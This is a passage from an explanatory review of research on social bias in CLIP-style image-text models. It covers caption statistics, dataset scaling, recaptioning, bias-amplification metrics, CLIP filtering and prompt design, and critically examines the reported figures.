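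The tone of alt text also differs by the gender and race of the people pictured. The team scored tone with VADER, a rule-based program that rates text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and left out neutral captions. Of the remaining captions, 21% were negative for images of women and 33% for images of men, with average scores of 0.12 and 0.06. Middle Eastern people had the worst scores of any racial group, with 40% negative captions and an average of 0.03. The difference between men and women also appeared with a trained sentiment classifier. However, a hate-speech classifier gave higher scores to the captions of women's images, many of them pornographic. Its training focused on hatred of women and immigrants, which may explain some of the difference.

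### How well the counts predict a model's bias

Girrbach and colleagues started with several thousand words for social roles and traits. For each word, they found the captions in LAION-400M that contained it and whose images showed only men or only women. They measured the dataset's bias for the word as the share of those images that showed women, and the model's bias as the word's association score $d$ for women and men. They dropped words that appeared fewer than 100 times, which left 2,261 from the larger of two lists, and fitted a straight line to predict the model's bias from the dataset's.

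They judged the fit by its $R^2$. Let $m_c$ be the model's bias for word $c$, $\hat m_c$ the value that the line predicts and $\bar m$ the average over all words. Then

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c (m_c-\hat m_c)^2}{\sum_c (m_c-\bar m)^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means every word lies on the line, and an $R^2$ of 0 means the line predicts no better than the average does.

$R^2$ was 0.71 with photographs from LAION-400M itself, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets of photographs. Twelve CLIP models gave similar results. The fit was weaker for the shorter word list, perhaps because its adjectives often occur in captions that aren't about people. The team summarizes these results as 60–70% of gender bias.

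That percentage describes differences between words. It doesn't mean that captions cause 60–70% of the bias for any single word, such as "nurse". $R^2$ also doesn't measure how strong the bias is, so it can't show whether a model amplifies the bias in its data. If the model's bias for every word doubled, or shifted by the same amount towards men, the line would move but $R^2$ would stay the same.

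It is also weak evidence about cause. In the conference abstract, Girrbach and colleagues write that co-occurrence linearly "explained" this share of the bias, while in the full paper they write that a linear fit "predicts" it. The second wording is safer because any large collection of photographs from a society where most nurses are women will probably link nurses with women, so counts from one dataset may predict the bias of a model trained on another. In the same study, for example, counts from LAION-400M predicted the gender balance of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 with an $R^2$ of 0.64 and 0.63, even though these image generators were trained on subsets of the larger LAION-5B.

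I think a causal link is still likely, because the loss function provides a mechanism and the model can't have influenced captions written before it existed.

 
 Measuring its size would take models trained on altered data, and the experiments on data balancing in a later section come closer to that.

Even if the 60–70% were entirely causal, prejudiced wording would not account for all of it. The counts reflect both who is in the pictures and how the captions describe them, and they include every accurate caption of a woman who is a nurse.

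### What the counts leave out

Curvature in the relationship accounts for little of the remaining 30–40%, because fitting curves instead of a line raised $R^2$ by only one to three points. Some curvature is expected, since the ideal gap follows the logarithm of the odds, which gets steeper as a word's images approach all men or all women. Girrbach and colleagues did see CLIP's bias grow faster than linearly for the most male words.

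Indirect links between words may matter more than direct co-occurrence. If "scrubs" often appears in captions beside "nurse", and "nurse" often appears with women, the embedding of "scrubs" could move towards women even if the images captioned with it show as many men as women. Counting only direct co-occurrence would miss this. The team suggests studying these second-order links as the most promising next step, and also mentions the effects of the training method and amplification by the model.

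Words that occur about equally often with men and women tend to lie closer to men in CLIP's embedding, which doesn't fit the simple theory. The dataset has slightly fewer women, so an ideal model would make these words neutral or place them slightly closer to women. CLIP may represent men as the default person, or the test photographs of men may be closer than those of women to words about people in general.

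The fit is also poor within narrow topics. Nearly all of 59 crime words leaned towards men in both the data and the model, but the counts poorly predicted which words leaned furthest in the model.

The regression was inconclusive for race because too few captions paired the tested words with people who weren't White. A word that just meets the minimum of 100 captions might have only a handful for images of Black people and perhaps none for a smaller racial group, so its measured bias would be mostly noise. The crime-word counts show a racial pattern in the data, but nobody has shown how much of it reaches the embedding. The FairFace trial can't be used to measure this, because OpenAI trained CLIP on a private dataset with its own mix of captions.

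### Which training choices go with more bias

Another way to look for the source of bias is to compare many finished models. Ghate and colleagues tested whether bias in 131 CLIP models varied with the training dataset, its size, the network's design or the number of parameters. The models were trained on 26 datasets, used 55 designs and had between 102 million and 5 billion parameters. All 26 bias tests used pleasant and unpleasant things as the two sets of concepts. The researchers then used a regression to estimate each factor's effect with the others held constant, allowing a different baseline for each kind of test.

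Only the family of training data had a statistically significant effect. Models trained on data from OpenAI, LAION and most other large collections scored between 0.31 and 0.40 higher on $d$ than those trained on CC12M, a set of 12 million web images. Models trained on DFN, whose developers used a neural network to select high-quality image-text pairs, scored 0.61 higher. This filter was the best for accuracy, but it went with the highest scores on $d$. The authors suspect that such filters ignore how groups are represented, and the next section covers whom they exclude.

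"Bias" in these scores covers more than prejudice. Eight of the 26 tests compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. A model that links flowers with pleasantness has arguably learned something correct, and more accurate models showed stronger links (the correlation with accuracy was 0.56 for flowers and 0.78 for instruments). DFN may therefore score high partly because it is a better model. In the gender tests, a positive score means that women are closer to pleasant things than men are, which matches the tone of the alt text in LAION-400M. More accurate models scored lower on the gender tests in two of the four combinations of image and text.

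CC12M is also an unusual baseline. It was chosen as the dataset expected to give the least bias, because its makers replaced people's names with a general word for a person. It is small, so a model trained on it may be weaker and have weaker associations of every kind. Apart from CC12M and DFN, the large collections differ by less than 0.1, so the study gives stronger evidence that unusual datasets stand out than that every choice of dataset matters.

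### Does more data reduce bias?

In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) found less gender bias, on average, in models trained on more image-caption pairs. They used nine models to rank faces by similarity to phrases such as "a photo of a smart person", then measured how far the top 1,000 departed from the expected balance of men and women. A score of 0 means the balance was as expected, and 0.2 means one gender's share was about 22% higher than expected. Four models trained on 400 million pairs averaged 0.20, four trained on 15 million averaged 0.24, and one trained on 5.6 million scored 0.29.

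But each size came from a different source: OpenAI's private collection, Flickr, and a mixture of web images and videos. The differences could be due to the captions in each source, and the comparison can't separate their effect from that of size. The groups also overlap. The best model trained on 15 million pairs scored 0.206, almost the same as the 0.202 of an OpenAI model with the same image encoder.

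Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, made a closer comparison by keeping the network the same and changing the dataset from LAION-400M to LAION-2B. Each model chose one of eight labels for each of 597 photographs from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone has a neutral expression and wears the same grey T-shirt. The labels were "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows how often the models chose "criminal" for men, first with the smaller dataset and then with the larger. ViT-L networks are larger than ViT-B networks.

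| Network | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% | 42% → 10% |
| ViT-B-32 | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% | 89% → 10% |
| ViT-L-14 | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% | 0% → 29% |

With more data, the smaller networks labeled men "criminal" less often, while the larger one did so much more often. The abstract reports a 65% increase for Black men in the larger network, but the rate actually rose by 65 percentage points, to more than six times its earlier level.

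Whether the larger dataset made the model more biased depends on which labels one counts. In the paper's full breakdown for the larger network, "criminal" rose by 63 points for Black men while "suspicious person" fell by 65. The model had mostly replaced one offensive label with another, and "human being" gained only about one point. For White women, "criminal" rose by 21 points and "suspicious person" by 34, so across all offensive labels the change was far worse for them than for Black men. For Asian men, "human being" rose by 50 points, but "criminal" also became more common.

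Such large swings are less surprising given that the test scored the labels against one another. It multiplied each cosine similarity by 100 (equivalent to a temperature of 0.01), so a shift of one or two hundredths in similarity could move many faces from one label to another. Birhane and colleagues warn that using different labels, or a different sentence or network, could reverse the results.

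The evidence for the larger network is also thin. The team tested 14 trained models, but only three network designs were trained on both datasets, and only one of those was large. The datasets also differed in filtering as well as size, with a looser filter for LAION-2B. Judging by their names, the models trained on LAION-2B also processed about 32 to 34 billion examples in training, compared with about 13 billion for the others. The team mentions that differences in batch size may have played a part.

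Other comparisons don't support a general rule. Girrbach and colleagues cite work by Al Sahili and colleagues (2025) in which moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B doubled the gender skew of CLIP models. In the same work, of two models trained on about 400 million pairs each, the one trained on LAION-400M had more gender bias and OpenAI's had more racial bias. Ghate and colleagues found no significant effect of dataset size across their 131 models, which they say contradicts Berg and colleagues. However, a dataset's size and source tend to change together, so their effects are hard to separate in a regression, and a modest effect of size could have gone undetected. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) extends the comparison to more than 190 models and 24 training datasets, and concludes that scaling alone doesn't sufficiently reduce bias.

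The mathematics of the loss may explain why the studies disagree. Pointwise mutual information depends on proportions, so ten times as many pairs with the same mix of people and captions would not change the ideal embedding. More data would bring a model closer to that ideal, and a larger network could match it more closely. Associations that the model had learned too weakly from the smaller dataset would then become stronger, and those it had exaggerated would become weaker. In practice, larger datasets also come from different sources and are filtered differently, which changes the ideal embedding.

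## What changes when models write or select the captions?

Developers of newer datasets often use one model to write new captions for web images and another, often CLIP, to select the image-text pairs that score well enough to keep. Either step can pass an existing model's biases into the next model's training data. Rewriting can also remove some bias, because a model that describes only the picture won't copy an insult from the alt text.

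### How recaptioning works

Recaptioning replaces or enriches existing captions with text written by a model. Li, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, describe doing this for about 1.3 billion web images from a dataset called DataComp-1B. They named the result Recap-DataComp-1B and built it in three steps:

1. They connected CLIP's image encoder to LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, through a small network that turns the encoder's vectors into input for the language model.
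2. They trained the small network on 558,000 image-text pairs, then trained it together with the language model on 665,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises about images. CLIP's encoder stayed frozen.
3. They gave the finished captioner each image with a request to be "as descriptive as possible", and limited the answer to 128 word pieces.

The new captions are nearly five times as long on average. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rated the original and new captions for 10,000 images on a five-point scale, based on fluency and how well they matched the image. The new captions averaged 4.14, compared with 3.71 for the originals.

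The main benefit for developers is better retrieval, which means finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. To train new CLIP models on the finished dataset, the team randomly chose either the original or the new caption for each image, with a fixed probability. The table gives results for one size of model trained on different mixtures of original and new captions. The last column shows the share of COCO images for which the model ranked a correct caption first.

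| Original captions in the mixture | ImageNet accuracy | COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.7% | 57.3% |
| 80% | 69.2% | 61.5% |
| 50% | 67.2% | 61.9% |
| 0% | 36.0% | 53.0% |

Replacing a fifth of the captions improved retrieval by four points and barely lowered ImageNet accuracy, but replacing all of them nearly halved that accuracy. This may be because the new captions can leave out the specific names that ImageNet tests. In one of the team's examples, the alt text for a photograph of a bird was "Western Kingbird", while the new caption described a small grey and yellow bird on a branch without naming the species.

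The same loss of outside knowledge could reduce some social bias. In the earlier hospital portrait example, web authors wrote "nurse" because they knew the sitter's job. A captioner that described only what was visible would omit the job, which would weaken the link between women and nursing. But captioners also infer details that aren't visible, and InternVL3-8B's uneven use of crime words for people in LAION-400M, described earlier, may partly reflect such inferences. The captioner behind Recap-DataComp-1B also receives every image through CLIP's encoder, so errors in how CLIP represents people can affect its captions.

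How developers use the long captions can also affect bias. *CLIPS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that shortening model-written captions improved retrieval at every model size tested. Its method therefore trains the encoder on one randomly chosen sentence from each long caption, alongside the original alt text. With this and a second training task, a large model ranked a correct caption first for 75.5% of COCO images, compared with 70.8% for SigLIP. If the chosen sentence is a guess about someone's job or mood, the guess becomes a complete caption, with no accurate description around it to weaken its effect.

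### What counts as amplification?

A model trained on biased captions might weaken the bias, reproduce it at the same strength or make it stronger, which is called bias amplification. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gave the best-known example, using imSitu, a dataset of photographs labelled with an activity and the people and things involved in it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images labelled "cooking", but in only 16% of the images the trained model gave that label.

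To measure this, let $c(o,g)$ be the number of images that show activity $o$ performed by a person of gender $g$. The bias score is that gender's share of the activity:

$$b(o,g)=\frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'}c(o,g')}$$

Amplification is the score in the model's predictions minus the score in the training data, for whichever gender has more than half of an activity's training images. For cooking, it is $0.84-0.67=0.17$. The average over 212 activities was 0.05, and fewer than half of them showed any amplification. The average was larger, at 0.072, for activities where one gender had at least 70% of the training images.

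A model trained to match its data can exaggerate it, partly because guessing the majority when unsure makes it more accurate. Suppose the model recognises cooking in a picture where the cook's gender is unclear. If it always answers "woman", it is right 67% of the time. If it answers "woman" at random in 67% of cases, it is right only $0.67^2+0.33^2\approx56\%$ of the time. Always answering "woman" is therefore more accurate, but it raises the share of women in the model's answers for these pictures from 67% to 100%. For this alone to raise the overall share to 84%, gender would have to be unclear in about half of the cooking pictures.

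Amplification can also happen with an embedding that has learned its data perfectly. If the embedding gives "woman" a probability of 67% for every unclear picture of a cook, it has not amplified the bias in its data, but a program that outputs the most probable label will call every one of those cooks a woman. The rule for choosing a label causes the amplification, and a system that used the probabilities themselves would avoid it.

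### Which way does the bias run?

When a model links keyboards with men too strongly, it may be adding keyboards to pictures of men or taking people near keyboards for men. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, separate these errors. For a group $a$ and an object $t$, with a hat marking the model's prediction, they compute

$$\Delta_{a\to t}=P(\hat t\mid a)-P(t\mid a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Delta_{t\to a}=P(\hat a\mid t)-P(a\mid t)$$

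They average each quantity over all groups and objects, reversing the sign for pairs that occur together less often than chance would predict.

Applying this to the 2017 model's predictions on COCO changes the diagnosis. Men appeared in 70% of the images with keyboards, and the model labelled the person as a man in 78% of them. But it predicted a keyboard in 0.20% of the images of men, fewer than the 0.32% that contained one. The model was therefore mislabelling gender because of the keyboard, and was not over-predicting keyboards for men.

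The original measure also misclassified some objects as linked with men. It classified ovens this way because men appeared in 56% of the images with ovens. But COCO has so many images of men that chance alone would give a higher figure, so ovens are actually linked with women. When the model amplified that link, the original measure counted the change as a reduction in bias.

A more basic problem was the cut-off for calling someone a man, which led the model to predict "man" for 75.6% of images when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cut-off until the shares matched, without changing what the model had learned, and the average amplification on COCO fell from 0.040 to 0.001 on the original measure.

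Low amplification also doesn't make a model fair, because a perfectly accurate model reproduces the bias in its data without amplifying it. In simulations reported in *DPA* (2024), the directional measure stayed at zero for balanced data even as the researchers made the model's predictions more biased.

### Measuring amplification in whole captions

Counts of objects and genders miss much of what a caption conveys. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, proposed a measure called LIC, short for Leakage for Image Captioning, which tests how well a classifier can guess a person's gender from the rest of the caption. They replace words such as "woman" and "his" with a placeholder, then train one classifier on human captions and another on a model's captions for the same images. Let $s_i$ be a classifier's confidence in the true gender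 for caption $i$, and let $r_i$ be 1 if its guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i r_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{LIC}=S_{\text{model}}-S_{\text{human}}$$

A classifier that guesses at random with 50% confidence has an $S$ of 25 on a scale of 0 to 100. A positive LIC means the model's captions reveal gender more than human captions do. Because people use a more varied vocabulary than captioning models, the team also replaces any word in the human captions that the model never uses.

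Human COCO captions scored about 39 and captions from nine models scored between 43 and 51, so every model had a positive LIC (its score minus the human score), ranging from 3.7 to 11.8. The model with the highest LIC had an added step intended to reduce gender bias. That step reduced the share of captions with the wrong gender from 12.9% to 7.7%, but the model's other words became more stereotyped and its LIC rose from 7.2 to 11.8.

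LIC scores depend on the language model that turns captions into vectors for the classifier. With a small network trained from scratch, the weakest captioner scored 3.7. With BERT, a pretrained language model fine-tuned for the task, the same captioner scored −0.8, which would mean it reduced the bias. The ranking of the captioners stayed broadly similar, so LIC is better suited to comparing captioners than to deciding whether one amplifies bias.

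Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, introduce DBAC, a directional version of LIC, and its results differ from LIC's for many of the same models. All 13 captioners they tested reduced bias from gender to objects, but eight increased bias from objects to gender. Those eight were among the ten models trained on COCO's captions. A comparison with COCO's captions can't show amplification in the other three, because they weren't trained on them.

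Part of the disagreement probably comes from DBAC's formula, which multiplies the classifier's accuracy by how often the object's name occurs in the captions. A captioner that mentions fewer objects would therefore appear to reduce the bias from gender to objects, even if its captions revealed gender just as clearly. Anyone claiming that captioners in general amplify bias needs to specify the measure and the direction of the bias.

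### Do richer captions contain more gender bias?

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024), in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, applied LIC and other measures to recaptioning. They compared COCO's human captions with three enriched versions for the same training images:

- ShareGPT4V captions come from GPT-4V and average 166 word pieces, compared with 11 for COCO.
- FuseCap uses several vision models to extract details, which ChatGPT merges with the original caption. These captions average 40 word pieces.
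- CapsFusion has ChatGPT merge the original caption with one from BLIP, an older captioning model. These average 17.

The team then trained a copy of BLIP on each set and had it caption COCO's validation images. In the table, the number before each arrow is for the training captions, and the number after it is for the trained model's captions. "Objects mentioned" is the percentage of labelled objects that the captions name. "Recall disparity" is the average difference, in percentage points, between how often captions name an object in images of men and in images of women. The last column is the percentage of captions that name at least one object that isn't in the image.

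| Captions | Objects mentioned | Wrong gender | LIC | Recall disparity | Invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 42.6 → 45.7 | 0 → 3.1 | 0 → 5.5 | 7.0 → 7.8 | 0 → 4.7 |
| ShareGPT4V | 61.7 → 56.3 | 2.5 → 3.4 | 17.4 → 14.3 | 24.9 → 30.5 | 20.7 → 21.5 |
| FuseCap | 59.4 → 56.9 | 3.2 → 4.8 | 14.3 → 17.3 | 9.9 → 16.3 | 9.2 → 13.2 |
| CapsFusion | 44.6 → 48.0 | 1.4 → 4.2 | 1.2 → 6.3 | 7.6 → 8.8 | 3.5 → 7.2 |

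The abstract reports that models trained on enriched captions amplify gender bias by an average of 30.9%, but the paper doesn't show how this figure was calculated. The closest match is recall disparity, whose average over the three enriched sets rises by 31.1%. Averaged the same way, LIC rises by 15% and wrong gender by 75%. For ShareGPT4V, the most detailed captions, LIC fell while recall disparity rose, so whether the trained model amplified the bias depends on the measure. The change from training to validation images could also explain part of any difference.

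COCO's own increases are hard to interpret. LIC compares captions with human ones, and COCO's training captions are those human captions, so they score zero. They are also the reference for gender and for invented objects. Any model trained on them could therefore hardly avoid scoring worse than they do on all three measures.

Comparing the four trained models avoids these problems because they all captioned the same validation images. The model trained on ShareGPT4V had a LIC of 14.3, compared with 5.5 for the one trained on COCO, and its recall disparity was nearly four times as large. It assigned the wrong gender only slightly more often, in 3.4% of captions compared with 3.1%. The CapsFusion model was close to the COCO model on LIC and recall disparity. Training on long enriched captions therefore produced a captioner with more gender bias by two of the three measures, and this comparison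 is better evidence than the 30.9% figure.

Hirota and colleagues conclude that more descriptive captions carry more gender bias, citing an $R^2$ of 0.99 between LIC and the share of objects mentioned. This fit uses four sets of captions that fall into two pairs, with COCO and CapsFusion low on both measures and FuseCap and ShareGPT4V high on both. A straight line will fit two tight clusters well whatever the relationship between the measures. The captions in the two pairs also differ in length and in the models that wrote them.

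A longer caption also gives the classifier more to work with. If a caption accurately mentions a beard, a dress or a handbag, it reveals gender without stereotyping anyone. Recall disparity has a similar weakness, because it ignores the direction of the difference. ShareGPT4V named handbags more reliably in men's images than in women's, the opposite of what a simple stereotype would predict. (It might resemble the marking by human annotators described earlier, where writers mention what they don't expect.)

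Some errors are less debatable. One COCO image has the human caption "A snowboarder in shorts and a t-shirt jumps in the air", but ShareGPT4V's caption describes a young man doing a skateboard trick. The researchers give this as an example of a caption that gets gender wrong. Other enriched captions add people who aren't in the picture.

The experiment trained a captioner, which learns to predict the next word, rather than a contrastive encoder. Recap-DataComp-1B's developers also usually mixed in original captions. The results show that enriched captions contain more gender information and more errors, but not how much of either an encoder would learn.

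### The bias amplification paradox

Sometimes a model seems to amplify bias only because researchers compare it with the wrong captions. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, demonstrate this with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder and learned from LAION's captions. They chose 62 occupations and generated 500 images for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For each occupation, amplification is

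$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in training images whose captions name the occupation. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated ones, so $A$ is $40-25=15$ points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

The training captions, however, are worded differently from the prompts. About 60% of them state the person's gender, and writers mention it more often when it is unexpected. For mechanics, 68% of captions for pictures of women stated the gender, compared with 30% for pictures of men. Women therefore made up a small share of the engineers whose captions had no gender word: 10%, the same share that the model generated from a prompt without one.

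Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison fairer in stages. Leaving out captions with gender words reduced average amplification to 8.66 points. Using only the captions most similar to the prompts, but keeping gender words, reduced it to 6.76, and doing both reduced it to 4.35. When they used the original training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 for captions without gender words. The model had mostly learned the pattern in its data, including the captions' tendency to specify gender for women in male-dominated jobs.

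Some amplification remained after matching. It was still 8.72 points for one of the four prompts, "A portrait photo of" followed by the occupation. The explanation also doesn't change the result for someone who types "an engineer" and gets nine men out of ten. People tend to write short prompts, and short prompts draw on the most skewed part of the training data, so the output is more biased than the dataset as a whole even if the model has reproduced every kind of caption faithfully.

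Tests of embeddings usually use plain sentences such as "a photo of an engineer", while counts of the training data include every caption containing "engineer". A difference between the test results and the counts can therefore look like bias amplification when it comes from how people mark gender in captions.

### What models add when a disability is mentioned

Gender is the most studied bias in model-written captions, but one audit found frequent speculation about disability. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) gave 15 models 200 synthetic photographs of people at work and in everyday life. Each model first described the person in response to a neutral prompt, then described the same picture nine more times, each time with a prompt that added that the person might have a certain kind of disability. This produced 1,800 pairs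 of descriptions per model.

In the paper's example, the neutral description is of a person working at a computer in a tidy, calm office. The description generated after a mention of mental health disorders is of a "withdrawn and tense" person, in lighting that may reflect emotional strain. A second language model compared each pair of descriptions and flagged inferences that went beyond the neutral one. People with disabilities checked a sample of its judgements and mostly agreed with them.

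The rate of unsupported inference ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 94.3% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. Most models fell between 25% and 80%. Overt stereotypes were much rarer, at no more than about 10% for any model. GPT-4o had a low rate of unsupported inference, but it partly or wholly declined to describe the person in 42% of the pairs. Unsupported inference was most common for sensory and cognitive disabilities, at 73%. By race and gender, the models speculated most about White men and kept most closely to visible details for Black women.

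The images showed no disability, so the audit tested how models respond to a hint in the text, not how they describe a visible wheelchair or white cane. Ordinary recaptioning prompts contain no such hint. But FuseCap and CapsFusion give the language model the original caption, and if that caption mentions a disability, the model might embellish it in the same way. The audit makes this risk plausible but did not test it.

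### How a CLIP filter selects people

A model can also shape a dataset by selecting which image-caption pairs to keep. CLIP-based filtering, also used to build LAION-400M, keeps only the pairs that CLIP scores above a similarity threshold. DataComp-1B contains about one in ten of an initial 12.8 billion pairs, selected using CLIP scores, safety checks, duplicate removal and an image-based filter.

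Such a filter favours captions that agree with the associations CLIP has already learned. In the invented dataset from earlier, women made up 80% of the images captioned "nurse", and an ideal model placed the word 0.016 closer to women's portraits than to men's. Suppose a developer uses that model to filter captions, keeping only those with a similarity of at least 0.30. Similarity with "nurse" averages 0.290 for women's portraits and 0.274 for men's, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04. The filter keeps 40% of the women's portraits but only 26% of the men's, even though every caption is accurate.

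Women's share of the "nurse" images rises from 80% to 86%. If women still make up 45% of all images, an ideal model trained on the filtered data would have a gap of

$$0.01\times\ln\frac{0.86/0.45}{0.14/0.55}\approx0.020$$

at a temperature of 0.01. The association has grown by about a quarter, and nobody has written a biased caption.

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024) audited CLIP-based filtering on CommonPool, the unfiltered collection behind DataComp, and found that the filter excluded pairs relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. They call it "exclusion amplification" when a group already underrepresented in the unfiltered data also loses a larger share of its pairs to the filter. They had to infer people's groups from the images, text and source websites, so the rates depend partly on how accurate those labels are.

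Unequal exclusion could produce a performance gap, since the encoder would learn from fewer pictures of the excluded groups. It would not by itself create an association in an ideal model, for the same reason that a shortage of women would not. An association would grow if the filter removed mainly the pairs that went against a stereotype, as in the nurse example. The high association scores of models trained on the filtered DFN data, described in the previous section, would fit this explanation. But those scores also measure things other than social bias, and no experiment has isolated the filter's effect on social bias.

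### Training on model output more than once

Recaptioning and filtering can form a loop, because a new encoder may become part of the next captioner or filter. The closest experiment on repeated training and social bias used only text. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines bias inheritance, in which a model picks up bias from its training text or from a teacher model. In the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, generated text and was then trained further on a mixture of real and generated text, of which 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% was generated. In most conditions the prompts were designed to produce biased text, but one "neutral" condition gave no cues about gender.

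The training data for gender were 3,600 short professional biographies. Adding generated biographies made the model better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. The model also recommended higher salaries for both men and women, with a larger increase for men. Disparities in its hiring recommendations were largest in the neutral condition, so avoiding biased prompts was not enough to prevent the problem.

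The team then repeated the process for several rounds, each time mixing new real biographies with an equal amount of text from the neutral condition. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and the gap widened with each round. Accuracy at identifying professions eventually declined for everyone.

A larger trial with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the opposite result. After Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with generated ones, the model recommended higher salaries for women and lower ones for men, and selected women for jobs more often. They suggest that GPT-4o-mini's earlier fairness training may explain this. Generated text seems to strengthen whatever tendency the model that wrote it already has, which may not match the usual stereotype.

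The effect also depends on how much of the data is generated. Shares of 10% or 20% often improved performance on tasks less directly related to bias, such as detecting hate speech. The mix of real and generated data also affects general quality. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues in which models trained repeatedly on generated data irreversibly lost performance, and one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which keeping real data in the mix reduced the damage.

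Some of this probably applies to images. Patterns in a captioner's descriptions can enter the next model's training data, and which way they are skewed will depend on the captioner the developer chose. The size of the effect could be quite different, because the model in Li and colleagues' experiments made up people's biographies, while a captioner starts from a real photograph, which limits what it can plausibly write. Contrastive training would also reward associating a word such as "smiling" with women if the captioner used it mainly for them, but the word would have little effect if the captioner used it for nearly everyone.

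No published experiment appears to have measured social bias as this loop runs through several generations of image-text encoders. Even a single generation has not been tested directly, because work on encoders trained with model-written captions has concentrated on retrieval and accuracy. A single-generation test could use existing methods. The Recap-DataComp-1B experiments include CLIP models of the same design, trained on the same images with eleven proportions of original captions, from none to all. Computing the association score $d$ for each model would show whether bias rises or falls as model-written captions replace human ones.

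## How do generated and learned prompts carry bias?

In zero-shot classification, changing the prompt can change a decision about a person even though both encoders and the image's vector stay the same. A prompt can only change the text vectors or add new ones, so any bias introduced at this stage comes through those vectors.

### Choosing the classes

The simplest prompt is a list of class names written by a person. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) call the choice of names "class design" and illustrate it with the FairFace trial described earlier, in which adding the label "child" sharply reduced the share of young children given a crime or animal label. The breakdown by age in Radford and colleagues shows that the benefit went almost entirely to the young. The share halved among people aged 10 to 19, from 29.5% to 14.7%, but fell by no more than 1.3 points in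 any older group.

CLIP picks the label with the highest similarity, so adding a label can't increase the number of photographs labelled "thief". Most of the children who had received an offensive label moved to "child" when it was added, which suggests that they had received it because the other fourteen labels were for men and women and fitted them badly. Adults gained no better-fitting label, and between 9% and 19% of each adult age group still received a crime or animal label.

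Before the addition, 16.5% of photographs of men and 9.8% of photographs of women received a crime label. The published results for the longer list cover only age, so they don't show whether the addition narrowed that gap or the gaps between races.

CLIP is just as sensitive to the choice of labels for pictures of places. When Radford and colleagues tested it on identifying the main subject of surveillance images, it was right 91.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51.1% when they added a wrong option that closely resembled the right one, such as "parking lot with red car" beside "parking lot with white car".

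### Averaging over generated descriptions

A developer can also ask a language model to describe each class. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 for visual features that distinguish each class in a photograph, then turned each answer into a phrase such as "hen, which has a beak".

Let $x$ be the image's vector and $y_{c,1},\dots,y_{c,m}$ the vectors of the $m$ sentences for class $c$. The score for the class is

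$$s(c,x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\cos(x,y_{c,k})$$

and the program picks the class with the highest score. Neither encoder changes, and only the text vectors are new. Since every vector has length one, averaging the scores gives the same result as taking the dot product of the image's vector with the average of the description vectors.

Bias can enter through what GPT-3 describes as typical of a class. It writes the description from the class name alone, without the images, and can get it badly wrong. For "Vespa", the make of scooter, it described a wasp, which is what the word means in Italian. For a class such as "doctor", it could write a description that fits some doctors better than others.

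Suppose GPT-3 gives four descriptions of "doctor". Three of them score the same for men and women, but "a shirt and tie under a white coat" scores 0.06 higher for images of men. The average gap is $0.06/4=0.015$. At CLIP's lowest temperature, 0.01, this changes the odds of "doctor" against a rival class with no link to gender by a factor of

$$\exp(100\times0.015)=e^{1.5}\approx4.5$$

If a woman's portrait has a 50% probability of being labeled "doctor" rather than the rival label, an otherwise identical portrait of a man has an 82% probability.

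These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of averaging. With one skewed description in ten, the factor falls to 1.8. If all four descriptions lean towards men by 0.06, it rises to about 400. Averaging dilutes the bias of a single skewed description, but not a stereotype that runs through the whole list or any bias attached to the class name, which appears in every sentence.

In the closest real case, Menon and Vondrick collected wedding photographs from various cultures and found that their classifier favoured Western ones. The classifier used descriptions written by GPT-3, which mostly had the groom in a tuxedo. But CLIP showed a similar bias when given only the word "wedding", so it is unclear from this test whether the descriptions increased the bias.

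The researchers then wrote alternative lists in which the groom wore other clothes, such as a dashiki or a kimono, and accepted "wedding" if any list outscored the other classes. Accuracy on the underrepresented weddings rose substantially. Some of that gain may have come from giving "wedding" more chances to win, and testing only on weddings wouldn't reveal this. Still, generated descriptions have the advantage that a person can read and correct them, as this example shows.

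### Does the meaning of the descriptions matter?

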